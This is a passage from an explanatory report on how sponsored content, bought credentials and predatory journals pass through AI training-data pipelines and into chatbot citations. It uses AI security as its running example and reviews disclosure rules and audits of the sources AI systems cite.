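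Much of this trade is hard to call fraud. In *The Credibility Problem in Extraordinary Ability Cases*, the immigration lawyers Mehta and Chowdhary (2026) describe many petitions with strikingly similar memberships, awards, judging invitations and press articles. They don't think repetition or payment is decisive, since some respected awards charge entry fees and many professionals hire publicists. They ask whether anyone in the field would have recognised the person without the visa. That is difficult to judge even for an official with the whole file, and harder for a language model, which has only the web pages.

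### What a bought profile leaves on the web

CBS News examined the credentials of people who had been through a "profile building" programme run by an Arizona company, the Next League Program. The company charged about $10,000, and its website used to promise participants at least one book, more than 100 articles, a patent and an institution of their own. At least seven participants who later got the visa held the same Globee Business Award. The award's website describes a "rigorous and comprehensive judging process", but immigration lawyers said that people who pay the fee get one easily. At least two participants had published in an Indian journal that advertised peer-reviewed publication within four hours of submission. The journal's editors said they accept only about half of submissions, and one of the two participants said her review took a few days. A few participants also set up a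 professional body, the American Association of Information Technology Professionals, and the programme's owner agreed to chair it so that a US citizen would head it. The company said that it doesn't sell or require any particular award or journal.

Suppose a software engineer buys a profile as an expert in AI security. A paper on detecting prompt injection with deep learning appears online, along with two papers by strangers that cite it, an award page that describes the engineer as a leading innovator, a jury list for next year's award that includes the engineer, and a trade-magazine interview that mentions all of these. When someone asks a chatbot who the experts on prompt injection are, its search returns four or five of these pages, which are on different domains, in different formats, and make consistent claims. They all trace back to one customer, but the only record of that is an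 invoice or a WhatsApp chat, which no crawler collects.

How much that matters depends on whether the pages are independent. Say that each page is three times as likely to exist if the engineer is a real expert as if not, and that before seeing any pages the odds of expertise are 1 to 100. With five independent pages, the odds become

(1 / 100) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2.43,

or a probability of about 71%. If one purchase produced all five, they count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 100, and the probability is about 3%. The numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't do this sum. But any system that treats the five pages as separate confirmations makes the same mistake, and nothing in the text of the pages warns against it.

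Training could have a similar effect without any search, because each of these pages puts the engineer's name next to the topic, and models have shown a slight preference for academic titles. Better documents also cite bad papers. Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* includes a summary of an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected authorship-for-sale scheme in neuroscience. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A model that was not trained on the original papers could still learn their claims from a guideline.

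All of this is an argument about what could happen. CBS News investigated visas and didn't check whether any AI system describes these people as experts.

The papers' content may do more damage than the names on them. Unlike vendors, who benefit from exaggerating threats, an author padding a CV benefits from reporting that a method worked. ChatGPT's fake papers had "impossibly positive results", and a bought paper on prompt injection would probably report a detector that catches nearly every attack. A model trained on many such papers could become too confident that the problem is under control.

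### Why a long publication list now means less

A publication list used to be decent evidence of expertise because it was hard for non-experts to build one. Titles, awards and publications have since multiplied, which makes each one weaker evidence. This credential inflation has several causes besides fraud, and some of them affect the best AI venues.

Azad and Banu (2024), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, counted 87,137 papers at 11 leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, one author had more than 80 papers across the 11. At that year's CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, about 1% of authors were named on over half of the papers. At IJCAI, which caps submissions at eight per author, those with five or more papers were named on less than 3% of the papers. Nobody can have done much of the work on 80 papers in a year, so a count that high mostly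 reflects how many people the author works with, though these conferences are peer-reviewed and the papers may well be good.

In November 2025 the analytics company Clarivate dropped 432 people from its list of highly cited researchers because of extreme publication rates. Grove (2026) reports in *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* that a preprint from the American University of Beirut found a 66% rise between 2019 and 2023 in the number of researchers outside physics with at least 40 papers in a year, while publications overall rose by 15%. Those figures cover science in general. Grove also cites the Italian researcher Giovanni Abramo, who found that very prolific authors' papers had more impact on average than their peers' papers, perhaps because these authors run big, well-funded groups. A huge output is therefore weak evidence of either misconduct or personal expertise.

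Citation counts can also be an unreliable sign of expertise. Retraction Watch (2026) describes a researcher who in some years received more citations than Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Reviewers of papers he handled as an editor had frequently suggested adding references to his work.

AI is now breaking the link between a paper and its author's knowledge. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of its previous two editions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if the organisers did nothing. They changed the rules, but the public list still shows 1,665 papers. They also note that ICLR, a big machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000 submissions in a year.

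STOC's organisers expect many mediocre papers. AI tools also now make it much easier to solve important open problems, so an author can submit a correct and valuable proof without understanding it. STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes all of them under the authors' names, and asks authors to disclose how they used AI. Every paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The conference wants speakers who can answer questions, as well as true theorems. Similarly, when a language model has to decide whose opinion on AI risk to trust, a correct paper is good evidence for its own result but may be weak evidence that its author is right about anything else.

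Preprint servers are also tightening their rules. In October 2025 arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, began to require proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for review articles and position papers in computer science (Singh, 2025). It later announced one-year bans for people who submit obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. The acceptance requirement could backfire slightly. Many arguments about AI risk are position papers, and an independent researcher who wants to post a good one on arXiv now needs an acceptance, which predatory journals sell. Whether the rule backfires depends largely on whether moderators can tell predatory journals from legitimate ones.

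### What nobody has counted, and who the authors are

Nobody seems to have measured the most important number, which is the share of the literature on AI security that comes from predatory journals or bought authorship. It can't be worked out from the 55 acceptances, because the Virginia Tech team picked journals that were already on a blacklist and recorded how they behaved, not how many real papers on AI security they publish. The visa figures don't help either, because they don't include what applicants write about.

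Estimates for science as a whole are too imprecise to apply to AI security. *Shining the Spotlight* (Nissen, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than five million papers in which about 30,000 (0.6%) had been retracted or showed signs of coming from a paper mill, a firm that makes and sells fake papers. It also cites an estimate that the true number might be 100 times higher, which would make most of the five million fake if it referred to the same papers. Researchers could get a much better estimate for AI security by drawing a random sample of papers on, say, prompt injection from a broad index and having specialists check the venue, references and results. Automated detection, of the kind described in Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals*, might make a larger count feasible.

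Such a count would still group together very different people. Nissen and colleagues point out that spotting a predatory journal takes experience that early-career and unsupported researchers often lack, and that even publishing professionals confuse predatory journals with merely obscure ones. Burgiss and colleagues cite critics who accuse the blacklists of bias against developing countries and non-native English. Fees also influence where researchers publish. A researcher whose university won't cover a $3,000 fee may find a journal that charges a fifth of that, and one woman who published in the four-hour journal told CBS News that she had chosen it for its lower fees.

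Some of these authors will have done careful work. A student who tests whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Yoruba or Bengali, and publishes in the only journal she can afford, may have the best available evidence on that question. Her paper would appear in the same journal as the bought ones, so a model would have to read the methods to tell them apart.

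## What happens to such pages when training data is prepared?

Suppose a vendor runs a labelled advertorial about prompt injection on Information Security Buzz. Before a model trains on the article, programs collect the page, strip out its code, compare it with other pages and score its quality. AI companies keep most details of this process secret, but several research groups have published their methods and the resulting text. One such dataset is DCLM, a large collection of English web text from before 2023. It contains little about the security of today's AI agents, but the steps that produced it are standard.

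### How the crawler picks pages

DCLM's pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies part of the web and gives the copies away. When Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, asked how it selects websites, Sebastian Nagel replied for Common Crawl that each domain's "harmonic centrality" sets how many of its pages the crawler samples. This number measures how close a domain is to all the others if one moves along links:

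H(v) = the sum of 1 / d(v, u) over every other domain u

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, and a domain two links away adds ½. Suppose 2,000 domains link to a security news site and another 30,000 link to those. Together they add 2,000 + 15,000 = 17,000. A spammer who sets up 500 empty sites that link to his page gains only 500 if nobody else links to them. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate than PageRank, the better-known way of ranking pages by their links.

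The score applies to the whole domain, so an advertorial gets the same score as the reporting next to it. A vendor's text is therefore more likely to be crawled if the vendor pays a well-connected trade site to publish it than if it appears on a new blog. Paid articles on sites such as The Hacker News may also link to the vendor's site. If Common Crawl's map of the web counts those links, they bring the vendor's site closer to other sites, and the crawler may then take more pages from it. Common Crawl quotes a search marketer who used its domain rankings to investigate why AI systems recommend certain domains so often.

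Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls because its crawler tries not to overload servers and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone.

At this point the advertorial's disclosure is still intact, because the archive stores the page with all its code.

### What happens to the sponsor label

Next, an extraction program turns the page into plain text. It is designed to keep the article and drop the menus, adverts and footers around it. A publisher can mark an article as paid in three ways, and extraction affects each one differently.

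A visible sponsorship label usually survives if it is a sentence in the body, such as "This article is sponsored by Acme Security.", because it looks like the rest of the text. A badge above the headline is less likely to survive because it looks like part of a menu, and if the badge is an image, there is no text to extract. Some pipelines also delete short fragments. C4, an older public dataset, includes only lines that end in a punctuation mark. That rule would keep the sentence about Acme but remove the single word "Promoted".

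The second is the link attribute rel="sponsored", which marks a paid link for search engines. It is in the link's HTML code, where readers don't see it. Converting the page to plain text keeps the link's words but removes the code, including the attribute.

The third is a machine-readable description of the page. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for such descriptions, has a type called AdvertiserContentArticle for articles that an outside party paid to place. Publishers usually put this description in a script block, which text extractors delete.

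Extracting plain text from a page removes the two marks designed for machines. A developer who wanted to keep them would have to read them from the page's code before extraction and store them separately. The visible label sometimes survives, depending on the site's layout and the extraction program.

Extraction can also create errors. Civinini's *The Zombie Scientific Archive* describes how a scan of papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns into the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A mistranslation seems to have helped spread it to newer papers, and researchers have since found the phrase embedded in AI models.

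### Which copy remains

The same advertorial may also appear on the vendor's blog and on a few sites that syndicate it. Deduplication programs look for such copies and delete most of them. A common method breaks each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words and estimates what fraction of the runs two pages share:

similarity = runs that appear in both pages / runs that appear in either page

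If two copies have 1,000 runs each and share 950, their similarity is 950 / 1,050, or about 0.90. A program with a cut-off of 0.75 would treat them as duplicates and keep one. This makes it less likely that a model will train on fifty copies of one press release. But the program doesn't select for the copy with the label, so it may well keep the one from the vendor's blog, which was never labelled.

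This method misses rewritten copies. If a journalist rewords the piece so that only 300 of the 1,000 runs match, the similarity drops to 300 / 1,700, or about 0.18, and both versions stay. For the 80% ransomware figure, deduplication would have caught Rosenquist's syndicated post, but not the separate articles in TechRadar and SecureWorld.

When the company Hugging Face built the public dataset FineWeb, it removed duplicates within each web crawl but not across crawls, because this produced better models. An advertorial that stays online for years can therefore appear in such a dataset many times.

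### What quality filters score highly

Most of the crawl is junk, such as shop listings, error messages and pages of keywords. Developers commonly use a classifier, a program that scores each page for quality, and discard pages with low scores. The scores depend on the examples they used to train the classifier.

DCLM filtered web pages with a small, fast classifier that looks only at the words and short phrases on a page. The classifier was trained to distinguish random web pages from a second set of text. That set combined answers to instructions, mostly written by AI, with popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM kept roughly the tenth of pages that looked most like the second set.

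For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, a language model graded several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller program learned to imitate the grades, and the team kept pages that scored at least 3. The grading instructions allowed a page to earn its first point even if it contained advertisements or promotional material. They also focused on school-level knowledge so that highly technical pages wouldn't crowd out the rest.

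An advertorial called "What is prompt injection, and how can you stop it?" would probably do well under both systems because it is professionally written, defines its terms, and gives readers steps to follow. A press release full of product names would probably do worse. The filters may therefore favour the advertorials that readers find hardest to recognise as advertising, like the shoe company's travel article in the FTC's example. They could also rank a vendor's introduction above a dense Alignment Forum post that doesn't resemble a school lesson.

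All this is a prediction based on how the teams trained the classifiers. The filters also remove much commercial junk, including thin affiliate lists, and keep clear explanations by people with nothing to sell. Both classifiers are public, so anyone could test the prediction by comparing scores for a few hundred advertorials and a few hundred independent articles on the same topics.

Developers mostly judge a filter by whether models trained on its output do better on tests. DCLM's filter works by that standard. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model trained on DCLM with one trained on RefinedWeb, the larger collection from which the classifier had selected DCLM's pages. The DCLM model averaged 55.7% on ten tests, and the RefinedWeb model averaged 53.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school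 and university subjects, the DCLM model scored 36.1% and the RefinedWeb model 32.4%. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the DCLM model scored 35.2% and the RefinedWeb model 36.7%, a difference small enough to be noise. None of the ten tests measures whether a model has picked up a sponsor's view of a subject, so a filter that let in more advertorials could still look like an improvement.

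### How much each source counts

After filtering, the developer decides how heavily to use each source. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, Common Crawl supplied 60% of the text. The collection was so large that less than half of it was used, while Wikipedia was used more than three times over. A claim from our advertorial would therefore have appeared more often in training if a Wikipedia editor had repeated it. Gao and colleagues point out that filtering also changes these proportions, because a quality classifier removes more from some kinds of site than from others.

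The web portion is distributed very unevenly across domains. Gao and colleagues counted pages by domain name in DCLM and found that the top 0.2% of domain names supplied 41.6% of the data and the top 2% supplied 65.1%. Most of the 41.6% comes from a long list of mid-sized sites with more than about 1,000 documents each, rather than from a few giants. English Wikipedia, the largest site, accounts for 0.256% of the documents, and the fifty largest domains, which include The Guardian, Business Insider and The Register, add up to only about 4.2%.

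A trade site that has published several articles a day for ten years could easily be on that list. In principle, a curator could cover two-fifths of the corpus by examining a small fraction of domain names. But each decision would apply to a whole site, and trade sites publish paid articles alongside real reporting. The overall figures may also be a poor guide to AI security, because specialist sites and vendors' blogs probably supply a much bigger share of the text on such a narrow topic.

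The domain name is the only clue to a page's source that normally remains after these steps, because public datasets tend to store it beside the text. Developers usually leave it out of training, but they can include it through a technique called metadata conditioning.

### Reputable journals block crawlers more often

Predatory journals present a different problem, because the reputable work that might outweigh them is often harder to collect. In *Analyse de l'impact des restrictions d'accès à l'information scientifique*, a 2025 study from the University of Mons, Viseur compared the robots.txt files of thousands of journal websites. The predatory journals came from librarian Jeffrey Beall's well-known blacklist. The others came from the Norwegian register of journals, which has three levels. Level 2 is the highest, level 1 journals meet basic academic standards, and level 0 holds the rest,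 including some predatory journals.

| Group | Sites | Blocked Common Crawl | Blocked OpenAI's GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory journals | 1,134 | 0% | 0.18% |
| Level 0 | 4,070 | 1.89% | 3.39% |
| Level 1 | 7,169 | 5.36% | 7.04% |
| Level 2 | 537 | 15.08% | 27.37% |
| Domains with the most journals | 50 | 19.35% | 48.39% |

The 0.18% is two sites. The people who run predatory journals may not have thought about blocking crawlers, since a quarter of their sites had no robots.txt file, compared with about a tenth of the level 2 sites. The last row is less reliable than it looks, because its percentages fit a total of 31 sites, not 50. Some files were probably unreadable. ScienceDirect, Elsevier's platform, blocked Viseur's script from reading its robots.txt. The objection is mostly to AI crawlers, since only 0.08% of the non-predatory sites blocked Google's search crawler.

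Viseur concludes that training data may contain too much poorly checked science and calls this "validation bias". A bias in that direction is plausible, but the study didn't examine any training data, and several things could make the effect smaller or larger. Beall stopped updating his list in 2017. Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file, and publishers have stronger ways to keep them out. Nearly three-quarters of the level 2 sites didn't block GPTBot, though many of their articles are behind paywalls. The richest developers can buy access. Viseur mentions a deal between Microsoft and the publisher Taylor & Francis, and notes that smaller developers don't have this option.

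For AI risk the gap is probably narrower than in most fields, because researchers post so much of their work as free preprints, and a model can often learn from the preprint when the journal version isn't available. ArXiv accounts for 8.96% of the weight in the Pile, a public training dataset from 2020. Viseur also cites a study that found that nearly 80% of the computer science preprints it traced later appeared in a journal or conference.

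Simon Linacre of Cabells, a company that keeps a list of nearly 20,000 predatory journals, told Civinini that it was "safe to assume" AI models had already covered these journals to some degree, because almost all are open access. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one given the blocking rates.

Pirated collections could reduce the imbalance. Viseur refers to reports that Meta and OpenAI used material from Library Genesis, a pirate library of books and articles where publishers' robots.txt files and paywalls don't block access. But when a journal retracts a paper, it puts the notice on its own website, and a copy that someone uploaded earlier stays as it was. A model trained on that copy would learn the claim without the retraction. Viseur doesn't estimate how many retracted papers the collection holds. Human researchers keep citing retracted work even when the notice is in plain view.

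### What AI companies disclose

Outsiders can download DCLM and search it for a particular advertorial, but they can't do this with the data behind ChatGPT or Claude. The EU's AI Act makes developers publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Companies must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled themselves, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2025, and have until August 2027 for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

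If a company's crawl resembled DCLM, the top 10% of domains would make up at least 65% of it. A list of those domains would show whether Information Security Buzz, Forbes or a given vendor's blog was a major source. It wouldn't show which articles someone had paid for, because the form has no field for that. The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

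The form has gaps even for its own purpose. Companies don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They also don't have to list the domains of pages they get from Common Crawl rather than their own crawler, and need only name and describe the dataset. Pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering don't count as training content. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether companies should work out the top 10% separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or for everything together.

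Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that an exhaustive search found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Many more appeared as enforcement approached. But in August the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not state which version of Common Crawl they had used, which outsiders need to know to look up the pages.

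OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) names Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, GPTBot. The form asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists types of site, including technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". A security trade site might belong to that last category, or might not be in the data at all. OpenAI says it filtered for quality and removed duplicates, but doesn't say how it defined quality. It also used a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which domains to exclude, which shows that filtering by source is practical when a company has a reason to do it.

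Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar. It names Common Crawl and describes technical documentation, reference sites, document-sharing sites and maths sites instead of listing domain names. Anthropic adds that the data includes domains ending in .com, .org and .net. Neither company mentions sponsored content.

The companies may have a case that this is enough, because the Commission's notice describes the domain list as a summary in "narrative form", which sounds like a description. But the form clearly calls for names. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, is investigating compliance, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it thought should have one but didn't. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a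 D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The French company Pleias got an A+ for both, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus model got an A and an A+. The grades are for the documents, not the data, but they show that a developer can fill in the form properly.

Outsiders could use the open pipelines to learn more about what happens to sponsored content. They could collect 1,000 labelled advertorials about AI security, look them up in Common Crawl's public index, and run the archived pages through the published extraction programs and classifiers. This would show what share of the pages the crawler collected, what share kept a visible label, and what share passed each quality filter. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same pages through their own pipelines and publish the three percentages without revealing any domain names.

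## How often do AI answers cite paid or low-quality pages?

Outsiders can't inspect most training data, but chatbots that search the web usually list the pages they cite, so anyone can collect and check them. Two companies published large counts in 2026. Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026) reported that paid and advertorial content made up 0.3% of more than 25 million links. The Berlin agency GetCited found that 25.4% of 106,758 citations in English-language answers led to a page that disclosed a commercial interest (Rijo, 2026, *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*). The second figure is about 85 times the first, mostly because the companies counted different things.

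### What each company counted

Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations (PR) teams, classifies links the way the PR trade does. It counts 84% of citations as "earned media", meaning coverage that a company neither wrote nor paid for. The categories in its December 2025 report, *What is AI Reading?*, include journalism, press releases, academic research and corporate blogs, but not affiliate content. A magazine's list of the best laptops, with tracked links to shops, would presumably count as journalism. The report also lists Bankrate and NerdWallet among the top finance sources for every model. Both sites earn money from companies whose products they compare.

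Muck Rack's earned category also includes the blog of any company that the user's question didn't target. For example, if someone asks for the best AI firewall without naming a brand, and the chatbot cites a vendor's blog post that ranks the vendor's own firewall first, that post would seem to count as earned media.

Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* tested Google Search and five AI systems with 18,084 questions about software. Between 34% and 47% of the cited list articles were self-promotional. Of the self-promotional articles, 87% ranked the vendor's own product first and only 16% clearly disclosed who the vendor was.

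GetCited opened each cited page in an automated browser and searched it for 22 signs of commercial content. It found affiliate disclosures on 21.4% of citations, partner-content notices on 2.9% and advertising labels on 1.8%. It also found that 2.0% led to shopping sections the researchers listed by hand, such as Forbes Advisor and Wirecutter. A page can have more than one of these, so the shares add up to more than the overall 25.4%.

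Most of the 25.4% is therefore affiliate content, which isn't necessarily bad. A reviewer may test ten laptops honestly and still earn a commission on whichever one the reader buys. The closest match to Muck Rack's 0.3% is the 1.8% with advertising labels, which is six times as high. GetCited describes the 1.8% as an upper bound, because its scan also caught unrelated phrases such as "employer-sponsored plans". If partner content also counts as advertorial, GetCited's figure could be as high as 4.7%, about sixteen times Muck Rack's.

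Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. GetCited asked only which product or service to choose, such as "which payroll software should I choose?", across 748 product types. Muck Rack's sample prompts also include how to switch to a certain energy supplier, how one brand of running shoe fits compared with another, and how barley malt differs from corn malt, a topic few affiliate sites cover. The companies also tested different systems. GetCited used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, while Muck Rack's May 2026 count covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Perplexity, which only GetCited tested, had the highest commercial share in GetCited's data, at 31.1%.

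Neither method can detect a paid article that carries no label, such as an "Organic Article" that ran in The Hacker News. GetCited says the true share is higher because of missing disclosures, but it can't measure by how much. Muck Rack's December report doesn't explain how the company distinguished advertorials from the surrounding news.

Two smaller counts also suggest that affiliate content makes up a substantial share of these systems' citations. The marketing company LQ Digital put affiliate publishers at 16.1% of AI citations. Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center ran 160 Google queries and found that 84% of the earned media in AI Overviews belonged to "affiliate channels or publishers". That phrase is too vague to give an affiliate share, but it shows how easily one page can count as both earned and affiliate.

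Each company's figure suits its business. Muck Rack's chief executive said that earned media is "what AI trusts", and Muck Rack's customers are people whose job is to get that coverage. GetCited places comparison articles on media sites so that AI systems will recommend its clients, and a high rate makes that service look worth buying. Both figures could still be roughly right, since they don't contradict each other.

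Both counts would miss the main way vendors' claims about AI attacks reached the press in the ransomware case. Under Muck Rack's categories, MIT Sloan's 80% paper would be academic research, TechRadar's story about it would be journalism, and Rosenquist's blog post would probably be a third-party blog, all of which count as earned media. GetCited's scan might flag TechRadar's page, but for the site's affiliate links, not for Safe Security's part in the paper.

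### The press release figure

Muck Rack's December report says that press releases on all sites had risen fivefold since July 2025, from 1.2% to about 6% of citations. The report's summary gives their share as 1%, but according to a later slide, that figure covers only direct links to three newswire sites, PR Newswire, Business Wire and GlobeNewswire.

PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what's fueling AI search today* reports that the overall share was down to 1.1% by May 2026. McCormick (2026), in *What is AI actually reading*, quotes Muck Rack's explanation that ChatGPT was citing them less. The share had fallen by about four-fifths, although comparing the 1% in December's summary with the 1.1% in May would suggest almost no change. Any figure of this kind can go out of date within months.

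Muck Rack found press releases almost only in answers about industry trends, where they appeared 3.5 times as often as in answers to "best of" questions. "What are the newest threats to AI agents?" is an industry-trend question, so a release like AvePoint's, with its 88.4% figure, is more likely to appear in the answer than the overall average suggests.

### From a share of links to a share of answers

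Users read answers rather than individual links, and a long answer has many chances to include a paid page. If each citation independently has a probability p of being commercial, an answer with n citations includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

ChatGPT averaged 19 sources per answer in GetCited's test. At Muck Rack's rate of 0.3%, about 5.5% of such answers would include a paid page. At GetCited's rate for ChatGPT, 22.5%, about 99% would include a commercial one. (Muck Rack counted only five citations per ChatGPT answer, which would reduce the 5.5% to about 1.5%.)

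| System | Average sources per answer | Commercial share of citations | Answers expected to include one | Answers that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19 | 22.5% | 99% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 31.1% | 98% | 89% |
| Google AI Overviews | 9 | 23.6% | 91% | 77% |

All three systems fall short of the prediction, which suggests that commercial pages cluster around certain questions. A question about pet insurance, where comparison sites earn commissions, might bring up six commercial pages, while one about a product that no affiliate scheme covers might bring up none. Clustering by topic may not explain the whole shortfall, because answers also vary in length and shorter ones have fewer chances to cite a commercial page.

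ChatGPT's answers in this test averaged 19 sources, about four of which were commercial pages. Perplexity's answers were slightly less likely to include any commercial pages, but 17% of them relied mostly on such pages, compared with 5% of ChatGPT's. These figures don't measure how much the commercial pages changed what the answers recommended.

### Audits by academics

University researchers have less commercial interest in the results, but their audits measured other things. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, mostly from topics that were trending on Google and X in the summer of 2025. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the ordinary search engines showed an average of 10.3 on their first page of results.

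The audit found no clear sign of that. The team scored sources with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. Bing scored highest, four AI systems fell between Bing and Google, and ChatGPT and Gemini scored below Google. But the ranking depends heavily on a few sites. Wikipedia supplied 32% of rated citations, and its converted score is −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. Gemini came last largely because 41% of its rated citations went to Wikipedia. Bing did well partly because 28% of its rated links led to bing.com. A reader who would give Wikipedia a higher score would rank the systems differently.

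The comparison of malicious sites is easier to interpret. Security companies had flagged 0.23% to 0.34% of the domains that the AI systems cited, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. On both measures, AI search was about as good as ordinary search. Like Common Crawl's link score, the credibility ratings apply to whole domains.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked whether the pages cited in AI answers were written by AI. They put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the 26,266 different pages cited in the answers. They could extract text from 19,154 pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. About 16% of those pages appeared to be AI-written. Copilot had the highest rate at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT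 at 7.3%.

The 16% figure is probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts in a controlled test, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23%. This estimate assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't confirm.

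An AI-written page can be accurate, and the audit doesn't show that anyone paid for these pages. The finding matters for sponsored content mainly because AI has made it much cheaper for vendors to publish explainers in large numbers. Almost all of the AI-written pages (97.1%) came from outside the 25 most-cited domains, so a filter that checked only those domains would miss almost all of them.

Neither audit has a category for predatory journals. Allaham and Diakopoulos found academic publishers among the most-cited domains but didn't assess individual journals. Claude's most-cited domain in Muck Rack's count was PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, so it matters in practice what share of such citations leads to weak journals.

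### Partisan sites that look like local news

In election coverage, partisan websites that present themselves as local newspapers are a close equivalent of unlabelled paid placements. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of how seven chatbots handled twelve of these websites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, with rates ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the text credited only a partisan site, whether or not other links followed.

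NewsGuard built its prompts around these twelve sites, so the 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general. The differences between chatbots are uncertain because each of the seven gave only 24 of the 168 answers. NewsGuard also benefits from the finding, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But only one of 81 answers included a warning, which is very few under any choice of prompts.

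NPR, the American public broadcaster, investigated a network of sites that seems to have been set up with chatbots in mind. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), a security firm traced 37 sites, all set up on 15 September 2026. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. The sites explicitly allowed AI crawlers, wrote many articles as questions and answers, and provided a machine-readable plain-text list of their articles. They used generative engine optimization without naming a sponsor. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and the national party committee denied involvement.

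About five weeks after the sites appeared, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven times. Google didn't show the sites on its first page of results. NPR asked each question only once in this test, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. After OpenAI responded to NPR's enquiries, NPR repeated one question five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

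ChatGPT relied most on the network where few other sources existed. For five Michigan city council candidates, it cited one of the network's sites in every answer. Researchers call such a topic a data void, where so little good material exists that a few pages dominate the search results. AI security has many data voids. When a vendor names a new kind of attack on AI agents, its own announcement may be the only page about it for weeks.

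An earlier test was more reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), conducted with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, although the two linked to state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. The false stories in that test had presumably attracted some fact-checking beforehand, while nobody had fact-checked the Kalamazoo Beacon.

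### A sample of AI security questions

None of these studies sampled questions about AI security. GetCited asked about shopping, Minuttia and Convex Works about software, the academic studies about trending topics or public affairs, and NewsGuard and NPR about elections and propaganda. The software study is the closest, but its share of vendors' own lists ranged from 12% to 76% depending on the software category, so borrowing a figure from another topic would be unwise.

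A useful sample would need several types of question, because the type strongly affects which sources are cited. A few hundred questions could be split evenly between buying ("What is the best tool against prompt injection?"), facts ("What share of ransomware attacks use AI?"), practical help ("How do I limit what an agent can access?") and wider risks ("Could an AI system resist being shut down?"). Researchers would ask the main chatbots each question several times through the ordinary web interface, and run the same questions on Google for comparison. With 500 questions, five chatbots and ten citations per answer, a single round would produce 25,000 citations. Even if only 0.3% of them were to paid pages, that would be about 75 citations.

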